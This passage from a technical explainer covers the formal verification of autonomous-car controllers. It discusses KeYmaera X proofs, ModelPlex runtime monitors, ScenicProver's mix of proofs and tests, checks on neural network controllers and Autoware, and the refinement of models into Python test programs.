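Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller. To exclude it, the engineer lists the changes that the surroundings must always be free to make. Here, the obstacle must be able to stay where it is or move further away. The engineer then proves that

invariant ∧ x_c ≤ new position → ⟨obstacle line⟩ (x_c = new position).

This means the obstacle can take any of the listed positions in every state the invariant allows. The researchers proved in KeYmaera X that if this formula holds and every cycle preserves the invariant, the controller does not depend on a helpful obstacle.

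The invariant x ≤ x_c fails this condition because it allows the state with 0.1 m left, in which the obstacle cannot stay where it is. A stronger invariant, v² ≤ 6(x_c − x), allows only states in which the car can still stop. It meets the condition, but the faulty controller doesn't preserve it, so the proof correctly fails.

The other error is an unchallenged controller. The safety controller is the same, but the model makes a stronger assumption about the nominal controller:

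```
a := *; ?(−3 ≤ a ≤ 2
          ∧ (v + a ≥ 0 → v + a/2 ≤ v²/6)
          ∧ (v + a < 0 → a ≤ −3))
```

With this test, the car never travels further in the next second than its braking distance, and the obstacle is always at least that far away. The car therefore cannot pass the obstacle during the cycle, even without a safety controller. If the car starts at rest, it never moves, because at v = 0 the test rules out every positive acceleration, so the safety theorem covers only a parked car.

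To rule out this error, the engineer removes the safety controller from the program and proves that at least one run then breaks the invariant. If no run breaks it, the original safety proof establishes nothing about the controller.

The team also corrected the safety controller. It now brakes if

x_c − x < v + 1 + (v + 2)²/6,

which leaves room to stop after a second of full acceleration. At rest, it refuses to let the car accelerate unless the obstacle is at least 1.67 m away. The table shows which versions the team could prove.

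| Model | x ≤ x_c alone | x ≤ x_c and the extra conditions | Stronger invariant and the extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting controller | proved | fails | fails |
| Unchallenged controller | proved | fails | not reported |
| Corrected controller | proved | fails | proved |

Even the corrected controller fails a condition with the weaker invariant, so a failed condition doesn't show that the controller is faulty. The engineer may only need a better invariant. Selvaraj and colleagues found that their invariant describes exactly the set of states from which the car can be kept safe. Control engineers already have formulas for such sets in simple systems.

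A model could meet both conditions and still leave out most of the dangerous situations. The engineer still has to decide which movements of the obstacle must remain possible, and one run that challenges the controller is enough to pass the other check.

### What is hard to write down

Perception is hard to specify because nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian or a lorry looks like in a camera image. Engineers can require a measured distance to be within, say, 3 m of the true one. But if the software misses the lead car, there is no measured distance to compare, and the car-following rule might not trigger braking.

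Predicting what people will do is also difficult. RSS doesn't require a prediction of what the driver in front intends, because it assumes only a limit on how hard the lead car can brake. A useful limit is harder to find for pedestrians. A car at 10 m/s that reacts in one second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 16.3 m to stop. If the model lets anyone on the pavement step out at any moment, the car cannot be proved safe when passing a pedestrian at that speed. Ruling this out in the model would limit the proof to pedestrians who stay on the pavement. Selvaraj describes a similar trade-off between false alarms from models that leave out too much detail and empty proofs from models that are too restrictive.

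Some terms in a formal model, such as a car's position along the lane, are meaningful only if the software has located the lane. This can be difficult on unusual roads, such as roadworks where cones cut across old markings or places where two lanes merge without a clear line. There, the software must first determine which car is the lead car, and a proof about following distance does not cover that decision.

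The requirement may also omit a real harm. The condition x₁ ≤ x₂ concerns only the car in front. The proper response sets no upper limit on the follower's braking, and the model contains no car behind it. Suppose the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and a third car, also at 25 m/s, is 30 m behind. If the third car takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 64.1 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the follower even though the safety theorem still holds.

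The requirement that engineers prove can also differ from the one they want. The in-lane proofs show that the car never exceeds a given speed at or beyond a given position. Selvaraj acknowledges that the step from this property to avoiding a collision was "assumed and not proved".

### Margins, bounds and checks on the road

Some of these problems have practical solutions. The RSS theorem uses symbols instead of fixed numbers, so an engineer who expects the brakes to deliver only 3 m/s² can require the 108.4 m gap without a new proof. The engineer still has to know what the brakes can do, and a cautious estimate makes the car keep a longer distance all the time.

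Engineers can treat measurement errors in the same way if they know how large the errors can be. Suppose the measured gap is wrong by at most 2 m and each measured speed by at most 0.5 m/s. In the worst case, the follower is driving at 25.5 m/s and the lead car at 24.5 m/s, which requires a gap of 83.5 m. If the measured gap is at least 85.5 m, which allows for the 2 m error, the true gap is long enough for the theorem to apply.

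A car can also use runtime monitors to check assumptions while it drives, but the warning may come too late. A following car's monitor might not detect that the brakes deliver only 3 m/s² until the car is already braking. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that the warning would also come too late for the exploiting controller, which makes its unsafe decision before any assumption about the obstacle fails.

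### Combining proofs with test results

When engineers cannot prove a property of a component, they can test the component and combine the result with proofs about the rest of the car. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this, based on Scenic, a language for describing scenarios and their probabilities. For each component, the engineer writes a contract stating what it guarantees and under which assumptions. The tool then combines the contracts into a claim about the whole system.

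One example is a simplified emergency braking system that must always keep the car more than 5 m from the one in front. It takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. If two of the readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the third reading is.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The radar is accurate to 0.1 m if the lead car is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed, as a manufacturer's guarantee |
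| The laser sensor is accurate to 0.1 m without rain or snow | Assumed, as a manufacturer's guarantee |
| The combined distance is accurate to 0.1 m when both guarantees apply | Proved from the two guarantees |
| The combined distance is accurate to 0.1 m in all other conditions | Tested in simulation |
| The controller brakes fully when the measured gap is too short | Proved |
| Full braking slows the car by a set amount at each step | Assumed for at least 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence |
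| The speedometer is exact | Assumed |

The team wrote the proofs in Lean 4, a language whose software checks every step. They also proved that the claims together imply the 5 m requirement. Writing these proofs by hand was slow. For a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes, and Lean also checked those.

Both sensor guarantees apply in about 35% of the braking scenarios. ScenicProver counts these as passes and simulates only the rest. In eight hours it obtained verdicts from 3,643 simulated runs, of which 197 exceeded the permitted error. Including the runs the proof covers, 5,322 of 5,519 passed. From this, the tool calculated with 99.9% confidence that perception is accurate throughout at least 95.59% of runs.

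The system can fail if perception or braking fails, so the tool adds the two largest possible failure rates:

4.41% + 1% = 5.41%.

The car therefore keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs. This lower bound holds even if both failures tend to happen together, for instance in heavy rain.

The confidence in this figure is 99.8%, because each of the two bounds has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If engineers repeated the whole procedure many times and their assumptions were true, the calculated minimum would be correct at least 99.8% of the time. This does not mean that the car is 99.8% safe, since up to about one run in 18 could still break the 5 m requirement.

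For comparison, Vin and colleagues tested perception in all conditions for the same eight hours and got a minimum of 91.55%. The tool's output shows that this test relies on the same controller proof and braking assumption and leaves out only the sensor guarantees, although they describe it as testing the system as a whole.

The two results don't fit together well. In the tests covering all conditions, perception passed in 93.9% of runs, clearly below the 95.59% minimum that the combined argument gives for the same scenarios. If the sensor guarantees held, the failure rate across all conditions should have been lower than in the difficult conditions alone, but it was slightly higher (6.1% compared with 5.4%). A likely explanation is that the simulated sensors' error sometimes exceeds 0.1 m even in conditions where the guarantees are supposed to rule this out. In that case, the 94.59% would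 not be a valid minimum even for the simulated car.

For a real car, the percentages would also depend on how closely the simulated sensors and traffic match real ones, a problem Vin and colleagues leave to future work.

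## Checking real controllers and neural networks against a proved model

The safety theorem for the two cars covers any follower that stays within the control envelope. The software in a real car may be thousands of lines of code or a neural network, and proving that it always stays within the envelope is hard. Checking whether it did so in one step is much easier, because this takes only a few measurements and some arithmetic.

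### From a proved model to a formula

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving such checks from a proved model. Each check, called a runtime monitor, is a formula that compares the states before and after an observed step to determine whether the model allows that step. A plus sign marks the later values, so a₁ is the follower's acceleration before the step and a₁⁺ is its acceleration afterwards.

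If α is the program and x stands for all the variables it can change, the formula to check is

⟨α⟩(x = x⁺).

This means that at least one run of α leads from the first state to the second. The safety theorem applies to every run of α, so it covers any such run. Strauss and Mitsch describe this as the new state inheriting the safety proof.

A car's computer can't easily evaluate this formula, which still contains a program with free choices and differential equations. ModelPlex therefore uses the rules of the logic to remove the program until only arithmetic is left. Take the line of the two-car program that controls the follower in free driving:

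`?(x₂ − x₁ ≥ safeDist); a₁ := *; ?(−8 ≤ a₁ ≤ 2)`

It changes only a₁, so the starting formula is

⟨?(x₂ − x₁ ≥ safeDist); a₁ := *; ?(−8 ≤ a₁ ≤ 2)⟩ (a₁ = a₁⁺).

A run gets past a test only if the condition is true, so each test turns into a condition joined to the rest by "and". A free choice can succeed if at least one value works, so it turns into "there is an a₁", written ∃a₁:

x₂ − x₁ ≥ safeDist ∧ ∃a₁ (−8 ≤ a₁ ≤ 2 ∧ a₁ = a₁⁺).

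The equation at the end leaves a₁⁺ as the only candidate. Substituting it gives

x₂ − x₁ ≥ safeDist ∧ −8 ≤ a₁⁺ ≤ 2.

For a moving follower in the proper response, the same steps give

x₂ − x₁ ≤ safeDist ∧ a₁⁺ ≤ −4.

The program can take either branch, so a step passes if it meets either formula. With both cars at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 78.1 m. If the gap is 80 m, the follower may accelerate at 1 m/s². If the gap is 70 m, the same acceleration fails the check, and so does braking at only 3 m/s².

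KeYmaera X can automate these steps if the control cycle contains no further loops and the equations of motion have exact solutions. It also proves that the final formula implies the original one. Mitsch and Platzer describe the monitor as the part of a proof that nobody can finish in advance, because it depends on what the car does. Checking the formula against one set of measurements takes time proportional to its length, so a car can do it in every control cycle.

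The derived formula fails as soon as the software chooses an action that the model doesn't allow, before the car has carried it out. Checking the safety condition x₁ ≤ x₂ directly would detect a problem only after the cars had collided. Checking the loop invariant would also be too late, because braking at 4 m/s² may no longer prevent a crash once the follower's stopping point lies beyond the lead car's.

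### Checking the action and checking the motion

The formula for the follower is a controller monitor. It checks the software's command before the command reaches the brakes or engine, but not whether the car then moves as expected. A model monitor covers the whole cycle, including the motion. For the follower, it adds the solution of the differential equations:

v₁⁺ = v₁ + a₁⁺t⁺

x₁⁺ = x₁ + v₁t⁺ + ½a₁⁺(t⁺)²

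0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ρ.

Here t⁺ is the time since the cycle began. Neither car's speed may be negative. The follower can't read the lead car's acceleration, so the formula only requires that some permitted acceleration could have produced the change in the lead car's position and speed.

Suppose the follower is driving at 27 m/s and its software commands braking at 4 m/s². After one second, its speed should be 23 m/s. If it is 24 m/s, the brakes delivered only 3 m/s² and the model monitor fails. The monitor also fails if the lead car slows from 25 to 16 m/s in one second, because that is braking at 9 m/s² and the model allows at most 8 m/s². In both cases the software's command may have been correct, in which case the controller monitor would pass.

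A failed motion check can also mean that the model is wrong. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives both kinds of monitor for a bouncing ball. In his model, the ball loses no speed when it bounces, which keeps the proof short. Real balls do lose speed, so both monitors fail on them, even though the theorem about the model is correct. Platzer adds that renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and repeating the proof would not make any car safer.

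Because sensors have errors, real measurements would almost never satisfy exact equations. Engineers can include these errors in the model and prove that it is safe despite them. The monitor then accepts a step if the model allows it for some true values within the error limits of the readings. Mitsch and Platzer did this for a water tank with an imprecise level sensor, a drifting clock and a disturbed flow.

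A wider tolerance causes fewer false alarms but makes the check less sensitive. Suppose each speed reading can be wrong by 0.5 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² for one second could then produce a measured drop of 3 to 5 m/s, so the monitor has to accept that range. Weak brakes that deliver only 3 m/s² could produce a measured drop of 2 to 4 m/s, so a single check may miss them.

### When a check fails

If a command fails the controller monitor's check, the car discards it and uses a fallback action that has been proved safe. For the follower, the fallback is to brake at 4 m/s² or harder. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the car can recover this way because the discarded command has had no physical effect. As long as the car moves as the model predicts, the theorem holds whatever command the main software issues.

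A failed model monitor is more serious because the car has already moved in a way the model doesn't allow. The follower can still brake, but the theorem no longer guarantees that braking is enough.

Mitsch and Platzer propose a third check, the prediction monitor, to allow for unexpected motion. Before the car carries out a command, it checks whether the loop invariant would still hold at the end of the cycle if the motion differed from the model by up to a stated amount. Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s with a gap of 80 m, and the follower's acceleration can be up to 0.5 m/s² higher than requested.

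| Requested acceleration | Gap needed if the car responds exactly | Gap needed with the error | Prediction monitor at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 78.1 m | 81.7 m | fail |
| 0 m/s² | 64.1 m | 67.5 m | pass |

The controller monitor would accept both requests. Engineers still have to know how large the error can be, and Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if the real motion can differ from the model without limit.

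Rounding can also cause errors, because the formulas assume exact real numbers. Mitsch and Platzer store each value as an interval that is certain to contain it, and let a check pass only if it holds for every value in the interval. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a toolchain that turns a proved model into machine code for the monitor and fallback. A chain of proofs in three theorem provers connects the model to the code, which the team also ran on robot hardware. The main remaining assumption is that the model of the physical surroundings is accurate, and the monitors check this while the robot moves.

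### Monitoring Autoware in simulation

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies this approach to Autoware's controller, which follows a planned path. Autoware's planner supplies the path as a list of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. The controller calculates the steering angle and acceleration needed to follow them.

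A faithful model of this controller contains trigonometric functions, which make proofs difficult in KeYmaera X. Ishii therefore adapted a simpler published model of a ground robot. It describes a single waypoint from the car's point of view, x metres ahead and y metres to the left. The controller chooses an acceleration a and a curvature k, which says how sharply the car turns. While the car moves at speed v, the waypoint's relative position changes according to

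x' = v(ky − 1)

y' = −vkx

v' = a.

If the car drives straight ahead, k is zero and the waypoint simply gets closer at speed v.

The controller may choose any values that meet the model's conditions. The waypoint must lie within a margin, set by an accuracy ε, of the arc the car is driving on. The acceleration must stay within fixed limits, and the car must have enough distance to reach the target speed before the waypoint. These conditions allow many control methods, including the ones Autoware uses.

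Ishii proved two theorems about the model. The safety theorem shows that the waypoint stays within the margin around the arc, and that the car's speed is in the target range whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. The progress theorem shows that if the car is moving forward and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of control actions brings the car within ε of the waypoint at the right speed. Neither theorem rules out collisions, because the model contains no other road users.

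The next step was to check whether Autoware meets the model's conditions. Ishii wrote the monitor by hand instead of generating it with ModelPlex. The tests were 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, a district of Tokyo. Each task ran both in Autoware's own simulator, which uses a simple model of a car's motion, and in AWSIM, which uses a game engine to simulate physics in more detail.

Ishii modified Autoware to publish the target waypoint's position and speed along with the car's own position, heading and speed. The steering angle and acceleration were already available. A script checked the recordings after the runs, so the monitor could not trigger a fallback. The script started a new stretch at every 50th recorded step and followed the car to the waypoint it was aiming for at that step. The table shows the results for an accuracy of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

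| Result for a stretch of driving | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions held, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions held, waypoint missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A condition failed on the way, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition failed on the way, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |

At this accuracy, the conditions held throughout about 84% of the stretches in the lightweight simulator and 77% in AWSIM. The theorems don't apply to the other stretches. At all 42 combinations that Ishii tried, the car reached the waypoint in every stretch where all the conditions held. This is an experimental result, because the progress theorem shows only that suitable actions exist, not that Autoware chooses them.

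To estimate Autoware's accuracy, Ishii looked for position and speed tolerances at which meeting the conditions and reaching the waypoint almost always coincided. If the tolerances are too strict, the conditions often fail; at 0.05 m and 0.8 m/s, they held in only 63.9% of stretches in the lightweight simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM. If the speed tolerance is too loose, the car more often reaches the waypoint despite a failed condition. In AWSIM, more than 98% of the stretches that reached the waypoint also met all the conditions, but only at 0.2 or 0.4 m combined with 0.8 m/s. Ishii therefore estimates the accuracy at about 0.2–0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

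These figures are not limits on Autoware's error, because some stretches could miss the waypoint even at 0.4 m, and at least 5.7% and 10.3% did at 0.2 m. The percentages also leave out tasks with no recording because planning or control failed (7 in the lightweight simulator and 19 in AWSIM). The AWSIM failures tended to happen in very tight bends. In some recordings, acceleration reached 2.5 m/s², although Ishii had limited the controller's output to 1 m/s² and the model allowed 1.5 m/s².

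### Why recorded runs do not cover other runs

If a monitor passes, the theorem applies to the steps it checked. On another route, the same software may reach a state where it chooses an action that the model forbids. For example, the follower's software might have a fault that makes it accelerate whenever the gap is between 40 and 41 m. If the gap stays above 80 m in every recorded run, every check passes because the fault is never triggered.

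Randomly chosen runs would at least give a statistical limit on the failure rate, but Ishii's stretches can overlap, so engineers cannot treat them as independent tests. A monitor that runs inside the car protects future trips because it checks each new command and can replace it. Ishii's check is fast enough for such a monitor, but Ishii leaves intervention to future work.

The alternative is to check the software's response to every possible input in advance. This is feasible for some neural networks, because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed that it is enough to prove

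loop invariant → controller monitor,

with the network's output as the new acceleration. For the follower, the network would receive the gap and both speeds, and return a₁⁺. The proof has to cover every gap and pair of speeds that the invariant J allows.

Wherever J holds, the formula guarantees that the network chooses an action the model allows. The original safety proof shows that such actions preserve J, so the result covers trips of any length.

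The check can skip states outside J, because the car never reaches them if the model is accurate. Including them would make the check impossible to pass. For example, a follower travelling at 25 m/s, 30 m behind a stationary car, will crash whatever the network does, unless its brakes are much stronger than the model guarantees.

Checking a network without a proof about the whole system can be misleading. Several research groups proved selected properties of neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but other researchers later found flights in which those networks led to near mid-air collisions. The proofs covered the networks' outputs but not how the aircraft moved in response.

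Stopping distance depends on the square of speed, but most tools for checking neural networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues developed a method that extends these tools to squares and other polynomial terms. If a network fails the check, the method can list every region of inputs where it fails.

### A highway network with no crashes in 1,000 runs

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used this method on networks that control a car in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. The task came from a case study for ABZ 2025, a formal methods conference. Each network receives the positions and speeds of up to five cars and calculates separate scores for braking, holding speed and accelerating. The car takes the action with the highest score.

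The team first wrote a model of two cars in one lane and proved in KeYmaera X that the cars never collide, even if the reaction time and braking force vary within limits. The team also proved that the three-action controller refines the original, more permissive controller, which means that the original can do everything the three-action controller can do in the model. The safety theorem therefore also applies to the three-action controller.

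The networks supplied with the case study used different actions from those in its written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the supplied setup, "brake" only lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If the car was driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowered the target to 15 m/s and the car sped up. A proof based on the specification does not apply to such a network, so the team trained a new one whose actions set the acceleration directly.

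This first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs in which the lead car made an emergency stop. All the runs started in states that satisfied the invariant, so the model guarantees that every crash was avoidable. The team attributes the failures largely to the training traffic. The simulated drivers rarely braked hard, and the network had learned to rely on full braking power, although the specification guarantees less.

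Prebet and colleagues then added two kinds of protection to the same network. A monitor replaces an unsafe action with braking. A shield picks the highest-scoring action that the formula allows. In the two-car example, with both cars at 25 m/s and 70 m apart, suppose the network scores accelerating highest and holding the speed second. Accelerating at 2 m/s² requires a gap of 78.1 m, so the formula rules it out, but holding the speed requires only 64.1 m. The monitor would brake, while the shield would hold the speed.

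With either method, the car had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking lead car. The shield held the speed in 6.3% of time steps, and the monitor never did. The proof behind these results depends on the simulator behaving like the model, but the simulator often didn't. A shield of this kind normally acts only while the observed motion matches the model, so it would have been inactive in most situations. The team therefore relaxed this check and required only that the current state satisfy the invariant. They also had to widen the permitted speed range because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside its own limits.

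They then trained a smaller network with two layers of 16 neurons. This time, 80% of the training runs started in states that satisfied the invariant, and at every control step each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking lead car, even without a monitor or shield.

When the team checked the controller over all the inputs allowed by the invariant, they found 11,059 regions where its action violated the formula. Simulating one sample input from each region produced thousands of crashes.

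| Check | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs, lead car braking hard | 996 | 0 |
| Input regions that violate the formula | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from sample inputs, ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from sample inputs, lead car braking hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Time to find the regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |

The team checked the first network with two cars and the second with two to five, and they also changed the braking limits, so the larger crash counts don't show that retraining made the network worse. The number of regions also doesn't show how large they are.

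The 1,000 successful runs are compatible with the thousands of crashes because the two sets of simulations started from differently chosen states. The successful runs started from randomly sampled traffic, which the team had thinned out to get enough starting states that satisfied the invariant. Completing 1,000 runs without a failure limits the failure rate for that kind of traffic to about 0.3%. The verification tool searched every allowed combination of positions and speeds, including those that such traffic rarely produces, and the team simulated only inputs where the tool had found a violation. The 8,713 crashes therefore show that the network has many faults, but not how often it would crash on a highway.

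A violation doesn't always lead to a crash, because the formula requires the car to be prepared for the lead car's hardest possible braking. In ordinary simulated traffic, where the lead car usually brakes more gently, about 44% of the sample inputs led to a crash. When the lead car braked hard, about 79% did.

### Crashes that vanish with smaller time steps

Some simulated crashes seemed to contradict the safety proof. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking lead car, the car crashed even when the team replaced the network's action with an emergency stop. The proof shows that an emergency stop is safe in all these situations.

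The cause was the simulator's numerical integration. It used Euler's method, which treats the speed as constant during each step, and its steps were too long. Suppose the follower brakes from 25 m/s at 4 m/s² and a stationary car is 79 m ahead. The table shows the stopping distance that a simulator calculates if it uses the speed at the start of each step.

| Steps per second | Calculated stopping distance | Result |
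|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.4 m | crash |
| 100 | 78.3 m | stops in time |
| Exact solution | 78.1 m | stops in time |

Prebet and colleagues found the same effect in highway-env. The crashes during emergency stops disappeared when they used smaller time steps, so those crashes were spurious counterexamples. In almost all of these cases, though, the network's own action still caused a crash. Discarding every case where braking also failed would therefore have hidden real faults in the network.

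The researchers call such differences the model-to-simulation gap. When the model and the simulation disagreed, they treated the model as correct because it followed the written specification. They acknowledge that this choice won't always be justified, and that engineers may not have a specification to show which is right.

### Bounding a steering network between tested images

The highway networks receive positions and speeds, which the invariant can describe directly. A network that steers from camera images receives thousands of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for all the images a car might see. Ghalan and colleagues avoided this problem by checking only blends of a clear simulator image with one showing fog, night or low sun from the same position, for every blend strength s from 0 to 1.

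They calculated how much the network's steering can vary over this range by bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a network calculates

max(0, s) − max(0, s − 0.5)

for s between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the output must lie between −0.5 and 1. The true range is only 0 to 0.5. The calculated range is too wide because it ignores that both terms depend on the same s.

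Splitting the range of s in half gives tighter bounds on the output. For s up to 0.5, the second term is zero and the output lies between 0 and 0.5. For larger s, the calculation gives a range of 0 to 1. Together, these ranges rule out negative outputs, which the first calculation could not. The steering study divided the range of s into 16 parts at each position and used a more precise method that bounds each neuron with straight lines. The computed range can be wider than the true one, but it never leaves out a possible output.

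The team then needed a limit on the steering error. For a car with wheelbase L driving at speed v, a small constant steering error δ, in radians, that lasts for T seconds moves it sideways by about

v²T²δ / (2L).

The simulated car had a wheelbase of 3.0 m, drove at 8.94 m/s and had 0.67 m of room on each side of its lane. With T = 1.85 s, the largest acceptable steering error is about 0.84 degrees. For some networks, the researchers proved that the average steering change over a whole lap stays below this limit, even if the strength of the fog or darkness changes independently at each position they checked.

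They examined four networks, two for a highway and two for an urban road. For each road, one network had trained only in clear conditions and the other in all four conditions.

| Road | Training | Neurons | Conditions proved within the limit | Conditions driven without leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | 5,152 | Fog | Fog |
| Highway | All four | 15,456 | Fog, night, low sun | Fog, night, low sun |
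| Urban | Clear only | 50,944 | None | None |
| Urban | All four | 101,888 | Low sun | Fog, night, low sun |

The table leaves out clear conditions, where the result is automatically zero because the clear image is the reference. The proofs and the simulated drives agree in 10 of the 12 remaining cases. In the other two, the urban network trained in all conditions drove safely in fog and at night, but the team could not prove that its steering stays within the limit. The proof failed because the network can exceed the limit, not because the calculated range was too wide. The team found patterns of changing fog and darkness along the road that push the average error to about 1.2 times the limit. The test drives never included such patterns because the simulator applies fog and darkness at the same strength everywhere.

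The team chose T to match when cars began to leave the lane in the highway tests, then reused it on the urban road. Unlike the highway study's formula, this limit doesn't come from a proof that the car stays in its lane. The calculation also compares the network's steering with its own steering in clear conditions, so it doesn't detect errors the network already makes in those conditions. In low sun, the urban network trained in all conditions used nearly all of its 0.67 m of room, even though its steering change was provably within the limit.

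Averaging over a lap can also hide errors. If the network steers too far left for half the lap and too far right for the other half, the average may be close to zero even though the car leaves its lane twice. The researchers chose the average because brief errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out on the road, but their formula also lets errors cancel when they are far apart.

All the evidence comes from CARLA, with one camera, a fixed speed of 20 mph and a network that controls only the steering. A blend of a clear and a foggy picture may not look like real light fog, and networks can react to small differences. The team tried an established mathematical model of fog, which reproduced CARLA's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. They also had to leave out rain, because CARLA draws it with random changes from one moment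 to the next, which a blend of two fixed images can't represent. The pictures come from positions along the driven route, so the proofs don't cover what the network would do if the car drifted elsewhere in its lane.

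## Carrying a failure found in a test back to the formal model

A crash in a test can come from the driving software, the simulator or the formal model. To find out which, engineers need to know how the program they tested relates to the model. Strauss and Mitsch derive the test program from the model, using steps that can remove behaviour but never add any.

### From a permissive model to a program

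The two-car model permits infinitely many runs, but a test needs only one. Strauss and Mitsch identify four kinds of choice that the model leaves open and the tester has to make. The last column shows one way to make them, so that both cars behave as badly as the model allows.

| Free choice | What the model allows | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Free driving or the proper response at exactly the safe distance | Free driving |
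| Acceleration | Any value within the limits | Follower: 2 m/s² in free driving, −4 m/s² in the proper response. Lead car: −8 m/s² until it stops |
| Duration of a cycle | Any time up to ρ | 1 s, or less if a car stops sooner |
| Number of cycles | Any number | Until the cars collide or both have stopped |

The tester sets quantities such as ρ and a_maxBrake before the run and they stay fixed, so they are not free choices in this sense.

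The resulting program should refine the model. A program α refines a program β, written α ≤ β, if β can reach every state that α can reach from the same starting state. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) treats a hybrid program as a relation between starting and final states, so α ≤ β means that the relation for β contains the relation for α.

For free driving, the deterministic program is

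`a₁ := 2; a₂ := −8`

and the corresponding part of the model is

`a₁ := *; ?(−8 ≤ a₁ ≤ 2); a₂ := *; ?(−8 ≤ a₂ ≤ 2)`.

The assignment `a₁ := *` can set a₁ to 2, and `a₂ := *` can set a₂ to −8. Both values then pass the tests, so the model can reach the same state. Strauss and Mitsch proved this symbolically for all positive values of a_maxAccel and a_maxBrake.

The published refinement theorem covers only free driving. To cover the whole control cycle, an engineer also has to prove refinement for the proper response and for the motion. The three results then combine into a proof for the whole cycle, because replacing one part of a hybrid program with a refinement of that part cannot let the whole program reach new states.

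The deterministic program uses a small language with only a few constructs, and each one has a direct translation into Python.

| Hybrid program | Python |
|---|---|
| `x := θ` | `x = θ` |
| `α; β` | `α`, then `β` |
| `(?P; α) ∪ (?¬P; β)` | `if P: α else: β` |
| `(?P; α)*; ?¬P` | `while P: α` |

Strauss and Mitsch proved that if the Python program finishes in some state, the deterministic hybrid program can reach that state too. They proved this for each construct in turn. For an `if` statement, Python evaluates P and, if P is true, runs the translation of α. The hybrid program can do the same by passing the test `?P` and running α.

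### Safety passes to the code, collisions pass to the model

When the refinement and translation proofs are both complete, the states that each program can reach from the same start form a chain:

Python program ⊆ deterministic program ⊆ model.

The Python program reaches only states that the model can reach. If KeYmaera X has proved that the model never reaches a collision, the program never reaches one either. If nobody has proved the model safe and the program reaches a collision, the model can reach that collision too, so its safety claim is false.

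Neither inference works in reverse. A Python program that never crashes shows little about the model, which permits many other runs. A crash in the model may also depend on choices that the Python program never makes. For example, code that always brakes at 8 m/s² may avoid a crash that the model allows when the follower brakes at 4 m/s².

The translation theorem concerns a program's final state, so the test program should stop when it detects a collision. The model can also stop at that point, because its repetition may end after any cycle and its motion may end at any moment within a cycle.

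### One crash, two verdicts

Suppose an engineer replaces the RSS formula with a fixed threshold of 50 m. In Python, the follower's rule is:

```
if x2 - x1 >= 50:
    a1 = 2
else:
    a1 = -4
```

In the test, both cars start at 25 m/s with a gap of 80 m, slightly more than the 78.1 m that RSS requires. The lead car brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops.

| Time | Gap | Follower's speed | Lead car's speed | Follower's action | RSS safe distance |
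|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 80 m | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | Accelerate | 78.1 m |
| 1 s | 75 m | 27 m/s | 17 m/s | Accelerate | 115.1 m |
| 2 s | 60 m | 29 m/s | 9 m/s | Accelerate | 145.1 m |
| 3 s | 35 m | 31 m/s | 1 m/s | Brake | 168.1 m |
| 4.2 s | 0 m | 26.1 m/s | 0 m/s | Collision | |

The follower hits the stationary lead car at 94 km/h. What this proves depends on where the engineer put the threshold.

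If the formal model contains the 50 m threshold, it allows any starting gap of at least 50 m and free driving at any such gap. The model then allows every action in the table, so the crash is a run of the model and refutes its safety claim. The engineer can stop looking for a better loop invariant, because no invariant can prove a false claim.

If the model contains the RSS formula and the threshold appears only in a hand-written controller, the crash shows that the controller is wrong, and the theorem about the model still holds. After one second, the gap is 75 m but RSS requires 115.1 m, so a follower obeying the model would have braked. Braking at 4 m/s² from that moment, it would have stopped 1.9 m behind the lead car.

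An attempt to prove refinement would fail for the same reason. The engineer would have to show that every gap of 50 m or more is at least the RSS safe distance, and the state after one second is a counterexample.

If the test had started with a 50 m gap at the same speeds, it would not have met the RSS theorem's starting condition, and the engineer could not have blamed the controller based on that theorem alone.

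A controller can also break the RSS rule without being dangerous. With both cars at 25 m/s and 70 m apart, RSS requires braking, but holding the speed for one more second is safe because it needs a gap of only 64.1 m. A failed refinement proof therefore shows that the theorem doesn't cover the controller, but not that the controller is unsafe, as a collision would.

### Where the chain breaks

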